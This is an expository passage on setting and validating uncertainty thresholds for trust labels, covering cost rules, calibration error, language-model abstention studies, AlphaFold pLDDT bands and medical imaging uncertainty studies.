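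On the measured turbine, the average error was 0.22 for high trust, 0.77 for medium and 1.11 for low. The labels are in the right order, but 6,401 of the 6,473 predictions were "high" and only four were "low", so the figure for "low" is very uncertain. On the other turbines, only 45% of predictions were "high". A percentile threshold fixes the share of each label in the data the developer used to set it, but the share can be quite different in other data.

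### Youden's index

Youden's index, also called Youden's J, is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect rule and 0 for a rule that flags outputs at random. The developer calculates it at every possible threshold and picks the threshold where it is highest. In the example, it is 0.52 at a threshold of 0.3, 0.54 at 0.4 and 0.50 at 0.5.

The rule includes an implicit judgement about how much missed errors matter relative to false alarms. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold by one row, which flags e more wrong outputs and m more correct ones. With 100 wrong outputs and 900 correct ones in total, the detection rate rises by e/100 and the false alarm rate by m/900. The index rises only if e/100 is greater than m/900, which happens when more than 10% of the outputs in the row are wrong. Flagging the row from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.120 to the detection rate and 0.076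 to the false alarm rate, so the index rises. Flagging the row from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.080 and 0.102, so the index falls.

That 10% cut-off is the base rate. When the error rate rises steadily with the score, maximising Youden's index means checking every output that is more likely to be wrong than average. This is sensible if checking starts to be worthwhile at the base rate. If errors do serious harm and checks take little effort, the threshold is too high.

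Researchers can also use the index to compare methods. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) use it to judge how well language models choose which questions to decline. When a model declines a question, they make it guess anyway to see whether it would have been wrong. When they told GPT-5 mini to reply "I don't know" if unsure, it declined 88% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right, for an index of 0.35. A threshold on the model's stated confidence caught fewer errors (66%) but also withheld fewer correct answers (18%), for an index of 0.48.

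The confidence threshold is clearly better by Youden's index, but 32% of the answers it accepted were wrong, compared with 22% for the simple instruction. A developer who cares most about the error rate among accepted answers could reasonably prefer the instruction, although the model answered only 29% of the questions when given it.

### Required rates

A required detection rate suits tasks where a missed error does serious harm. Meeting it can take many extra checks, because the last few errors often have scores similar to those of many correct outputs. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 catches six more errors but flags another 200 outputs, which is about 33 checks for each extra error.

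Before radiotherapy, clinicians need accurate outlines, called contours, of the tumour site and the organs around it. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that classifies a contour on one slice of a scan as "acceptable" or "revision required". The model runs 30 times on each slice with random parts of the network switched off, then calculates the entropy of the average prediction.

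The researchers sorted the model's verdicts on checked data from least to most uncertain. Moving toward the most uncertain, they tracked recall, the share of faulty contours that the model correctly marked for revision. They set the threshold at the point where recall first fell below 98%. Clinicians would review every verdict above the threshold, whether or not the model had marked the contour for revision.

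Each structure had its own threshold, from 0.77 for the bladder to 1.00 for the urethra, where the model met the target without any review. On new patients, recall was between 97.9% and 98.6%, close to the target in every case. However, the researchers created the faulty contours by shifting, resizing or roughening ones that clinicians had approved, so the result may not hold for the mistakes that real outlining software makes.

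Yan and colleagues proposed a recall of 100% for the prostate, the treatment target. This lowered the threshold from 0.92 to 0.11 and raised the share of verdicts sent for manual review from 3.2% to 33.9%. The stricter threshold reached 100% recall on the test patients.

Their recall differs from the detection rate defined earlier because it counts only the verdicts that the system accepts. Suppose there are 1,000 faulty contours, and the model is uncertain enough about 50 of them to send them to a clinician. At 98% recall, the model correctly marks 931 of the other 950, and 19 pass as acceptable. The requirement also doesn't limit how many good contours the model wrongly marks for revision. At the 98% setting for the prostate, 7.9% of the accepted verdicts were wrong, and most of those were false alarms.

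A limit on the error rate among accepted outputs is easier to explain to users, since it describes the outputs they will rely on. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm for image classifiers starts from such a limit. It also allows for sampling error, because a threshold that just meets a 3% limit on one batch may fail to meet it on the next.

This rule limits the average error rate, so it can admit outputs much riskier than the limit. At a threshold of 0.3, 2.8% of all accepted outputs are wrong, but the error rate in the last accepted row is 6%. Relaxing the limit to 5% would raise the threshold to 0.5, and the last accepted row would have an error rate of 15%. "At most 5% of accepted outputs are wrong" is therefore a much looser rule than "check anything with more than a 5% chance of being wrong", which gives a threshold of 0.2.

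### What errors and checks cost

The cost rule starts with a single output. Let p be the probability that it is wrong, L the loss if someone uses a wrong output, c the cost of a check, and r the share of errors that a checker catches. Accepting the output has an expected cost of

pL

Checking it costs c, and the checker misses a share 1 − r of errors, so the expected cost is

c + (1 − r)pL

Checking is cheaper when c + (1 − r)pL is less than pL. Subtracting (1 − r)pL from both sides leaves c < rpL, so the developer should have an output checked when

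p > c/(rL)

If an error costs $50, a check costs $2 and the checker catches 80% of errors, the threshold is 2/(0.8 × 50), or 5%. Doubling the cost of an error to $100 halves the threshold to 2.5%. If an error still costs $50 but the checker catches only 40% of errors, the threshold rises to 10%, because each check prevents less harm. The earlier example of a one-minute check assumed that the checker catches every error (r = 1) and measured both checks and errors in minutes instead of dollars.

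Many systems have another option, which is to discard the output and get the answer some other way. Suppose this costs d = $5, whether the output was right or wrong. Checking is cheaper than discarding when c + (1 − r)pL is less than d, or

p < (d − c)/((1 − r)L)

With the same figures, this is 3/(0.2 × 50), or 30%. The two thresholds give three labels.

| Probability of error | Accept | Check | Discard | Cheapest |
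|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.00 | $2.20 | $5.00 | accept |
| 5% | $2.50 | $2.50 | $5.00 | accept or check |
| 10% | $5.00 | $3.00 | $5.00 | check |
| 30% | $15.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | check or discard |
| 50% | $25.00 | $7.00 | $5.00 | discard |

The middle label, "check", is useful only if c is less than rd, which is $4 here. If a check cost $4 or more, the developer would do better to accept everything below a 10% chance of error and discard everything above it. The same is true if the checker catches only 40% of errors, because rd is then $2, the price of the check. The label can therefore stop being useful if reviewers become less attentive, as they may when they face too many alerts.

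If the only options are to accept or discard, the rule is to discard when p exceeds d/L, which is Chow's 1970 rule for the reject option. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes this rule in terms of confidence, as answering only when the probability of being correct exceeds a threshold set by the costs. Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to a rejected input. The version with r accounts for imperfect human checks.

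We can also compare the six rules by total cost. For the 1,000 outputs, accepting everything costs $5,000 and checking everything costs $3,000. The cost rule's threshold of 0.2 is the cheapest at $2,360, followed by 0.3 at $2,420, 0.1 at $2,520, 0.4 at $2,540 and 0.5 at $2,860. The 95th percentile, 0.7, costs $3,900, which is more than checking every output. Small errors in the threshold add little to the total here, so a rough estimate of L is far better than none.

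Adding the option to discard lowers the total to $2,180. The system then accepts 500 outputs, sends 400 to a checker and discards the 100 that score above 0.6. Of those 100, 52 are correct, but discarding all 100 is still the cheapest choice because identifying the correct ones would require paying for checks.

The derivation assumes that every error costs the same and that checkers never make a correct output wrong. If checkers wrongly changed 1% of correct outputs and each such change cost $50, the lower threshold would rise from 5% to about 6.2%. If some errors are much more expensive than others, and the developer can tell in advance which outputs could lead to them, those outputs need their own, lower threshold.

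### A cost threshold needs a probability

The 5% threshold is a probability of error, so the developer can't compare it directly with a raw score. In the example, an output with a score of 0.35 has about an 8% chance of being wrong. Someone who read that score as a 35% chance would discard it along with everything else above 0.3, for a total of 350 outputs, 268 of them correct.

The developer can first replace each score with the error rate in its row, the same correction used for poor calibration. The thresholds on the raw score are then 0.2, where the first row with an error rate above 5% starts, and 0.6, where the first row above 30% starts.

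Chance can make the measured error rate fall from one row to the next even when the score ranks outputs well. Isotonic regression corrects this by finding the best-fitting set of rates that never decrease as the score rises. If five outputs were wrong in the row from 0.3 to 0.4 instead of eight, its error rate would be 5%, lower than the 6% in the row before. Isotonic regression would merge the two rows and give both a rate of 14 in 250, or 5.6%.

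Moon tested how much it matters to convert a score to a probability of being correct before applying a threshold. The score was P(True), the probability a language model gives to "yes" rather than "no" when asked in a fresh conversation whether its earlier answer is correct. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0 and declining 0.75, so a model should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. Answering whenever the raw P(True) exceeded 0.75 earned an average of 0.65 points per question, less than the 0.75 available for declining every question. After Moon used isotonic regression on checked answers to convert P(True) to a probability of being correct, the same threshold earned 0.76.

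### Stating the threshold in a prompt

A developer can tell a language model the threshold and let it decide whether to answer, instead of comparing a score with the threshold. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose stating the threshold in the tests that developers use to compare models. In nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, the main score counts answers as right or wrong and gives no credit for "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore scores at least as well as one that admits uncertainty.

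Their proposed instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If q is the model's chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then above 0 only when q, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than t, so t is the best threshold to follow. This is Chow's rule with points in place of money. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for 0.75, which doesn't match its formula.) A 5% limit on the probability of error corresponds to t = 0.95 and a penalty of 19 points.

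Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty for an error should ideally reflect the harm it causes, but they consider this impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the user and the task. They argue that grading is fair even with an arbitrary threshold, as long as the instructions state it.

Moon tested whether models follow such an instruction. A correct answer scored 1 point, a wrong one 0 and declining t, a version of the scoring that rewards the same decisions. The main test used 12 checkpoints (saved versions of models), taken from three stages of training for each of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects.

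At t = 0.75, the checkpoints declined an average of 20% of questions. Moon then added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", and the rate rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points, so the explicit option to abstain affected the checkpoints far more than the value of t did.

With the extra line, the model already declined 93% of questions at t = 0.5, so it had little room to decline more. Without the line it had plenty of room, but raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 still lowered the share it declined by 5.5 points. Some checkpoints also declined a question at one threshold and then answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent unless their estimate of being right changed. These reversals affected 13.5% of questions on average and 40% for the worst checkpoint.

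Other changes in wording also affected how often the checkpoints declined to answer more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, they declined 35% of questions under one paraphrase of the rule and 10% under another. When they were told they could abstain but given no threshold, they declined 55%. A developer who saw only that a model declined more questions when given the rule could easily conclude that it was applying the threshold.

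Moon also ran a test in which the models didn't have to estimate their own chances of being correct. Each prompt gave a model its earlier answer and the probability that it was correct, and the model chose whether to give that answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

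These results cover short factual questions and open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Moon notes that in a later case study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models did decline more questions as t rose. At t = 0.75 and 0.9, though, all four scored lower than they would have by declining every question.

Rewards and penalties stated in a prompt can have some effect. Zong and colleagues told models they would score +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for declining, so answering scores better on average than declining only when the chance of being right is above 70%. They also asked the models to state their confidence and gave them a short list of principles about honesty. Of these, the reward for declining changed the models' behaviour most. Moon suggests that the two studies are consistent if models respond to whether declining earns a reward, and much less to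 the size of that reward.

### Thresholds outside the model and in its training

Applying the threshold t outside the model guarantees that raising t never leads to more answers. Moon had the 12 checkpoints answer every question, converted P(True) to a probability of being correct, and kept only the answers above t. The conversion used answers that had been checked for correctness, to questions from the same mixture of TriviaQA and PopQA.

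| Threshold t | Coverage with "I abstain" line | Coverage with external threshold | Accuracy of answers kept by external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 89% |

At t = 0.5, the external threshold scored 0.067 points per question higher than the "I abstain" line, and it scored higher for all 12 checkpoints. Most of that gain probably came from answering more questions, since Moon found no clear sign that using P(True) led to a better choice of questions. At 0.75, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. At 0.9, the external threshold scored slightly higher, but both methods scored about the same as declining every question.

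The advantage depended on using checked answers from the right source. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at t = 0.75, the external threshold accepted 29% of answers, and fewer than 75% of those were right. It scored lower than declining everything and 0.071 points below the "I abstain" line. From PopQA to TriviaQA, the threshold was too strict but still beat the "I abstain" line by 0.104 points at t = 0.5. Overstating the chance of being right does more damage than understating it, because at t = 0.75 each wrong answer cancels the gain from three correct ones.

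Training can make a model respond to a stated threshold, although early attempts failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces one failure to the training algorithm, which samples several replies to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight replies are correct, and each correct reply receives a reward of 1. At a threshold of 0.5, a wrong reply receives −1, which is 1.5 below the average. At a threshold of 0.9, it receives −9, which is 7.5 below the average. After the division, both become −1.73, so the model never learns that errors matter more at the higher threshold.

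He and colleagues removed the division. They also shrank all the rewards at high targets so that the largest penalties would not dominate training. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the break-even point. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 30,000 questions with randomly chosen targets. As the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%.

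In Moon's own training experiments, a model trained with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, although it should answer more questions at a lower threshold. Training with four thresholds fixed this. But when asked to keep replies to a few words, that model answered 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, up from 5% without the request.

The accuracy of the model trained by He and colleagues moved in the right direction but fell short of the target in the prompt. A target of 0.9 requires an accepted error rate of at most 10%, but about 19% of the model's answers were wrong. A model that answered only when its real chance of being right was above 90% would meet the target, so this one must have answered many questions on which its chance was lower.

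## Checking what error rate a label stands for

Users can't tell whether a model meets its target error rate until somebody compares its answers with known ones. To test a label, a developer gathers outputs that were not used to choose the threshold, has people identify the wrong ones, and calculates the error rate in each band. Each rate needs an interval around it because another batch would give a somewhat different result. The developer then compares the interval with the error rate the label stands for.

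Suppose the 1,000 answers in the first example are such a batch. Of the 780 accepted answers, 60 are wrong, or 7.7%. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of 6.0% to 9.8% for the error rate. A label defined as "at least 95% right" fails because the whole interval is above 5%. A label defined as "at least 90% right" passes because the whole interval is below 10%.

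### A band's average and its edge

The 7.7% is an average. The table splits the accepted answers more finely than before, into four slices by score. It also gives the error rate the scores imply if the developer reads them as probabilities.

| Answers | Number | Implied error rate | Wrong | Measured error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least uncertain | 400 | 2% | 8 | 2% | 1.0–3.9% |
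| Next | 200 | 7% | 14 | 7% | 4.2–11.4% |
| Next | 100 | 9% | 18 | 18% | 11.7–26.7% |
| Just under the threshold | 80 | 10% | 20 | 25% | 16.8–35.5% |
| All accepted | 780 | 5% | 60 | 7.7% | 6.0–9.8% |
| Flagged | 220 | 64% | 140 | 64% | 57.1–69.7% |

An answer from the slice just under the threshold has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, compared with an average of one in thirteen for all accepted answers. The average is useful to someone who uses thousands of accepted answers and wants to know how many errors to expect in total. The error rate in the last slice is more useful for deciding where to set the threshold. Flagging that slice as well would take 80 more checks and catch 20 more errors, or one error for every four checks. It would lower the error rate among accepted answers to 40 in 700, or 5.7%.

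A band with 7.7% errors in every slice would have the same average, but moving its threshold would only add checks. The developer needs to measure the error rate in each slice to tell the two bands apart.

### What expected calibration error can hide

Many papers summarise calibration in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts outputs into bins by their implied error rate, finds the gap between implied and measured rates in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more outputs:

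ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |measured rate − implied rate|

where n_b is the number of outputs in a bin and n is the total. With the four slices and the flagged answers as bins, the gaps are 0, 0, 9, 15 and 0 percentage points. The ECE is (100 × 9 + 80 × 15) / 1,000, or 2.1 points, which papers usually write as 0.021.

A developer who trusted this seemingly well-calibrated score would print "95% right" on a band that is 92.3% right, and would expect 10% errors in a slice that has 25%. The worst slice has little effect on the ECE because it holds only 80 of the 1,000 answers. Publishing the largest gap alongside the ECE would reveal the problem, although a very small bin can show a large gap by chance.

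Overestimates and underestimates of the error rate can also cancel out within a bin. Suppose the bin with 14 errors in 200 answers consists of 100 history questions with one error and 100 medical questions with 13. The measured rate is 7%, the same as the implied rate, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. But the implied rate is seven times the measured rate for history and about half the measured rate for medicine.

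### AlphaFold's four bands

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, produces one of the most widely used sets of trust labels in science. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, and AlphaFold gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT. The score estimates how well the predicted distances around that residue would match those in an experimental structure.

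*pLDDT*, a training page from EMBL-EBI, which hosts AlphaFold's database, lists four score bands. Scores above 90 are "very high", and both the backbone (the chain itself) and the side chains attached to it are typically accurate. Scores from 70 to 90 are "confident", which usually means a correct backbone with some misplaced side chains. Scores from 50 to 70 are "low", and those below 50 are "very low".

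In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) based the two upper cut-offs on measurements. They chose 90 because AlphaFold got a key side-chain angle right 80% of the time on recent structures for predictions scoring above it. Above 70, the backbone was generally correct.

They also compared the score with the agreement it is meant to estimate, using 2.8 million residues from 10,215 protein chains outside the training data. The score was very well calibrated on average, with a measured agreement of 88.9 at a pLDDT of 90 and 69.6 at a pLDDT of 70. But the correlation was 0.73, so the score accounts for only about half of the variation between residues (0.73² = 0.53). The score estimates a degree of agreement, so a pLDDT of 90 does not mean a 90% chance of being right.

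Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, counted the large errors in each confidence band. They laid each prediction over the matching crystal structure and measured the distance between the predicted and crystal positions of each residue's central carbon atom, in ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre).

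| pLDDT | Share of residues in the sample | Median error | Error above 2 Å |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 86% | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 10% | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 2% | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 2% | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The bands are in the right order, but about two thirds of all the large errors have the best label because so many residues do. In 1,000 residues, the top band would contribute 86 large errors and the other three about 44. The median of 0.6 Å does not reflect these errors. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend stating both the typical error and the share of very large errors, because a few residues are wrong by far more than a bell curve would predict.

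Whether an error above 2 Å matters depends on the task. In the New Mexico Consortium's *Researchers Assess AlphaFold Model Accuracy*, Terwilliger describes the errors in about 10% of the most confident predictions as "very substantial" and says they make those parts unusable for detailed work such as drug discovery. According to the paper, a median error of 1.1 Å may hardly affect a comparison of distantly related proteins, because their structures can differ by 2 or 3 Å.

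Some of the 10% arises because the test and the label measure different things. pLDDT estimates local accuracy, and EMBL-EBI warns that a high score for every part of a protein doesn't mean AlphaFold has placed those parts correctly relative to each other. A residue can be positioned correctly relative to its surroundings and still fail the overlay test because the whole region has shifted. When Terwilliger and colleagues removed such large-scale distortions, the median difference between predicted and experimental structures fell from 1.0 Å to 0.4 Å.

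Local errors remained even when the researchers attached the predicted side chains to the experimental backbone, which removed the effect of shifts. Among residues that scored at least 70, 20% of the side chains differed substantially from the experimental structure, and 7% of all those checked clearly contradicted the X-ray data.

The error rate also varies within the "confident" band. The band's average rate of large errors in this sample is about 24%, but the rate is 33% for scores between 70 and 80 and 22% for the upper half. The average is closer to the upper half's rate because five sixths of the band's residues score above 80. The same label would have a higher error rate in a set of proteins where more of the band's residues score in the 70s.

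UCSF RBVI's *ChimeraX AlphaFold pLDDT Coloring* (2026), part of the documentation for a program that displays proteins, discourages using the database's colours because they make a score just above 70 look much more trustworthy than one just below it. The database colours residues scoring 70 to 90 light blue and those scoring 50 to 70 yellow, while ChimeraX blends the colours gradually.

### What the low bands contain

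*Fold or flop* (Sarti and Cazals, 2026) reports that 30% to 40% of all residues in 49 model organisms score below 70, which puts them in the two lower labels. EMBL-EBI gives two possible reasons for a score below 50. The region may be naturally floppy, with no fixed shape to predict, or AlphaFold may lack the information to work out its shape. In the first case, the low score is useful because it helps identify a floppy region. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) describes AlphaFold's low confidence as a state-of-the-art predictor of such regions.

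The predicted coordinates in these bands range from nearly right to meaningless. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (2025) sorts low-scoring regions of human proteins by how closely their atoms pack together and how often they break the rules of protein geometry. "Near-predictive" regions look like ordinary folded protein and can be almost correct. "Barbed wire" regions are wide, loose coils with physically impossible geometry, and their coordinates have no predictive value. "Pseudostructure" regions have acceptable geometry but form isolated fragments that only resemble parts of a protein.

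Barbed wire mostly has very low pLDDT scores, while near-predictive regions tend to score higher. The two are about equally common near 50, so the boundary between "low" and "very low" partly separates them. Pseudostructure occurs from 20 to 70, so no pLDDT threshold can separate it from the rest.

A cut-off at 50 also discards some good predictions. One subunit of a protein complex that helps cells start making proteins had a "very low" score, yet its predicted structure closely matched the one researchers determined by electron microscopy.

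Examples like this show that some low-scoring regions are right, but they don't give an error rate. The researchers found 551 predictions with a near-predictive stretch of at least 30 residues. Only 129 of those proteins had an experimental structure, and only 35 had one that covered a significant part of the low-scoring region. Proteins that fold stably are easier to study in the laboratory and also tend to get high scores from AlphaFold. The few low-scoring regions that anyone can check are therefore unlikely to be typical.

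Kovalevskiy and colleagues treat predictions in the lower bands as starting hypotheses that particularly need independent experimental data. The geometry check is also useful because it can rule out barbed wire before anyone does an experiment.

### The same entropy threshold on two sets of medical images

The radiology study by Wienholt and colleagues shows how much a band's error rate can vary with the questions. They tested their entropy thresholds, 0.3 and 0.6, on two datasets. VQA-Med 2019 has 500 images from a teaching archive, with questions about the type of scan, the viewing plane, the organ or the abnormality. RadDataset has 206 images from routine hospital examinations, each with a confirmed diagnosis.

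The published accuracies and question counts give the number of wrong answers from GPT-4o in each band.

| Entropy | VQA-Med: wrong / all | Error rate | RadDataset: wrong / all | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 | 64 / 305 | 21% | 15 / 29 | 52% |
| 0.3–0.6 | 45 / 87 | 52% | 46 / 78 | 59% |
| Above 0.6 | 96 / 108 | 89% | 75 / 99 | 76% |

Entropy puts the bands in the right order on both datasets, but the same label would stand for very different error rates. At a threshold of 0.3, GPT-4o was wrong on 21.0% of the accepted questions from VQA-Med (teaching images) and 51.7% of those from RadDataset (hospital images). Only 29 RadDataset answers were accepted, so the error rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 69%, but even 34% is well above the VQA-Med rate.

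The table also shows that loosening the threshold on VQA-Med from 0.3 to 0.6 adds 87 accepted answers, 52% of which are wrong. The error rate among all accepted answers rises only from 21% to 28%.

Differences within a dataset can be even larger. GPT-4.1 was right on 76.1% of the 373 VQA-Med questions accepted at a threshold of 0.3, but it was much less accurate on some types of question.

| Question type | Accepted at 0.3 | Right |
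|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | 115 | 85.2% |
| Viewing plane | 117 | 77.8% |
| Organ | 110 | 83.6% |
| Abnormality | 31 | 9.7% |

Only three of the 31 accepted abnormality answers (10%) were right. GPT-4.1 was right on 12.8% of abnormality questions without any filter, so there is no sign that the threshold helped. Nine of the 44 answers (20%) in the supposedly less safe band, with entropies between 0.3 and 0.6, were right, but these counts are too small to show that the ranking was reversed. The 95% interval for three in 31 runs from 3% to 25%, which rules out an accuracy anywhere near 76%.

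Abnormality questions made up only 8% of the accepted answers, so they had little effect on the average. They are also the questions closest to a diagnosis, where a doctor might most want to use the label. A developer who validated the label on all four question types together would miss that it fails on abnormality questions.

Pooling the datasets hides similar differences, and some of the paper's pooled figures are inconsistent. The paper gives the combined accuracy for GPT-4.1 at 0.3 as 63.8%, but the separate datasets add up to 341 correct answers out of 499, or 68.3%. The reported gain of 13.5 points also implies 68.3%.

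Wienholt and colleagues suggest a strict threshold such as 0.3 for diagnostic support. They also say that in safety-critical use, a radiologist should verify any answer before acting on it. The hospital results support the advice to verify, because more than half of the answers that passed the strict threshold were wrong.

### Three uncertainty groups in spinal tuberculosis

In medical imaging, an "error" can be a wrong pixel or an unusable result for a patient. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report both in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis on fat-suppressed T2-weighted MRI*. They trained a network to outline diseased tissue and tested it on 50 patients from two hospitals that had supplied no training data. They computed entropy over repeated runs, as in the radiotherapy study, averaged it over each patient's pixels, and then divided the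 patients into three groups.

| Uncertainty | Patients | Mean score | Pixels wrong | Mean overlap with the radiologist's outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 0.22 | 2.1% | 0.91 |
| Medium | 17 | 0.49 | 8.7% | 0.85 |
| High | 16 | 0.79 | 18.4% | 0.78 |

The error rate rises steeply from group to group, so the labels rank patients well. But 2.1% is a share of pixels, not of patients with a bad outline. The overlap, called the Dice coefficient, is 0 when two outlines share nothing and 1 when they match exactly. The researchers call an outline unreliable if this value is below 0.80. The average in the high group is just below 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so some of its outlines were probably acceptable.

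A pixel error rate also depends on which pixels the researcher counts. Suppose a lesion covers 1,000 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image, and the program misses 300 of them but makes no other errors. Its error rate is 3% over the whole image and 30% over the lesion.

Duan and colleagues used a threshold of 0.52 to decide which patients need a review. They chose it with Youden's index on data from the training hospital. Of the outlines that scored below the threshold, 10.5% were unreliable, and they conclude that clinicians can rely on about nine in ten. But the test set was so small that their 95% interval for the error rate runs from 4% to 27%.

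Cases near the edge of the accepted band again look less reliable than the band's average. The paper gives detection and false alarm rates at several thresholds, and these imply that about five patients scored between 0.40 and 0.52. One or two of them, roughly a quarter, had unreliable outlines. Five patients are too few to establish the rate, but the rate matters because the researchers propose sending every case below 0.52 straight to automated measurement and surgical planning, with no mandatory review.

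Duan and colleagues also report an ECE of 0.092 over ten bins, which is hard to reconcile with their figures for the three groups. The mean score exceeds the pixel error rate by 0.20 in the low group, 0.40 in the medium group and 0.61 in the high group, so the average gap is at least 0.20 however the groups are weighted. The ECE must therefore come from scores on another scale or from a different selection of pixels.

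Entropy is not a probability of error. A pixel with a 10% chance of being wrong has an entropy of 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error rates in the three groups are better evidence than the ECE, which assumes the score is a probability.

Nine physicians in the study also judged outlines with and without a map of the uncertainty. With the map, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Neither result shows that they accepted fewer bad outlines. The map did highlight the faulty area in four of five obvious failures.

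These figures come from fairly clean scans. The researchers excluded 90 of the original 300 patients, including 34 with severe distortion from metal and 18 with very small lesions. They acknowledge that this may have made the program look more accurate than it would be in ordinary practice.

### When the grader is wrong

All these error rates depend on the reference answers being correct. Suppose 2% of the outputs in a band are wrong, and the grader misjudges 3% of both the correct and the wrong outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, the grader marks an average of 19.4 of the 20 wrong ones and 29.4 of the 980 correct ones as errors. The measured error rate is 48.8 in 1,000, or 4.9%, and most of the recorded "errors" are correct outputs.

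If e is the true error rate and g is the grader's error rate, the measured rate is

m = e(1 − g) + (1 − e)g

The same grader would measure a 26.5% error rate in a band where the true rate is 25%, which is close enough for most purposes. Grading mistakes distort the measured rate most in the bands with the fewest errors, and those bands usually have the labels with the highest stated accuracy. This grader would find 3% errors even in a perfect band, so its counts alone could never confirm a label of 99% accuracy.

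A developer who knows g can correct for it:

e = (m − g) / (1 − 2g)

With a measured rate of 4.88% and g at 3%, this correction recovers the true error rate of 2%. But if the developer believes that g is 2%, the corrected rate is 3.0%, and if they believe it is 4%, the corrected rate is 1.0%. It is safer to have a second person recheck the outputs that the first grader marked as wrong. In the example, that takes 49 checks and can remove most of the 29 false errors.

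Having two people grade the same sample gives a rough estimate of the grading error rate, g. If each independently misgrades 3% of outputs, they will disagree on 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or about 5.8%, of them. When both make the same mistake, they agree, so g can be higher than the estimate.

In the radiology study, a medical student trained by two senior radiologists reviewed the answers and passed uncertain cases to them. The radiologists could correct errors in those cases, but not mistakes the student felt sure about. A few such mistakes would hardly change the 52% error rate on hospital images, but they would matter a lot for a band that was supposed to be 99% right.

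Even good experiments give an imperfect reference for protein structures. Terwilliger and colleagues compared pairs of crystal structures of the same molecule in different crystal arrangements and found that 5% of the residues differed by more than 2 Å. The rate for AlphaFold's top band is 10%, twice as high, so ordinary variation between crystals is unlikely to explain all of AlphaFold's error.

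Whether a prediction is correct can depend on the protein's state. EMBL-EBI gives the example of 4E-BP2, where AlphaFold confidently predicts a helix that forms only when the protein binds to a partner. The prediction has the same label whether or not the protein is bound, even though it is wrong for the unbound protein.

The reference can also depend on the system under test, because researchers now often use AlphaFold's predictions to help build experimental structures. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* cites four structures built this way in which near-predictive regions matched the experimental data well. These four are weaker evidence than structures built without the prediction, because a model builder who starts from a prediction may leave its mistakes in place.

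In the tuberculosis study, a single radiologist drew all the reference outlines. Duan and colleagues argue that the link between uncertainty and pixel error supports their evaluation even if those outlines are imperfect. But a blurred lesion boundary could make the network uncertain and the radiologist's outline somewhat arbitrary. Some of the 18.4% error in the high group may therefore be disagreement over where the lesion ends. A second radiologist's outlines of the same scans would help measure that disagreement.

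## How many checked cases a threshold needs

Even with perfect grading, a threshold that showed few errors on the calibration set will usually do worse on new outputs, because the developer chose it for a record that was partly luck. Suppose the developer wants at most 5% of accepted outputs to be wrong, and a threshold with a true error rate of 8% accepts 50 of the checked outputs. There is a 23% chance that two or fewer of the 50 are wrong, which gives a measured error rate of at most 4%. If the developer tries ten such thresholds, each on its own batch, there is a 92% chance that at least one appears to meet the 5% limit. Thresholds tried on the same batch share many accepted outputs, so the risk grows more slowly with each added threshold.

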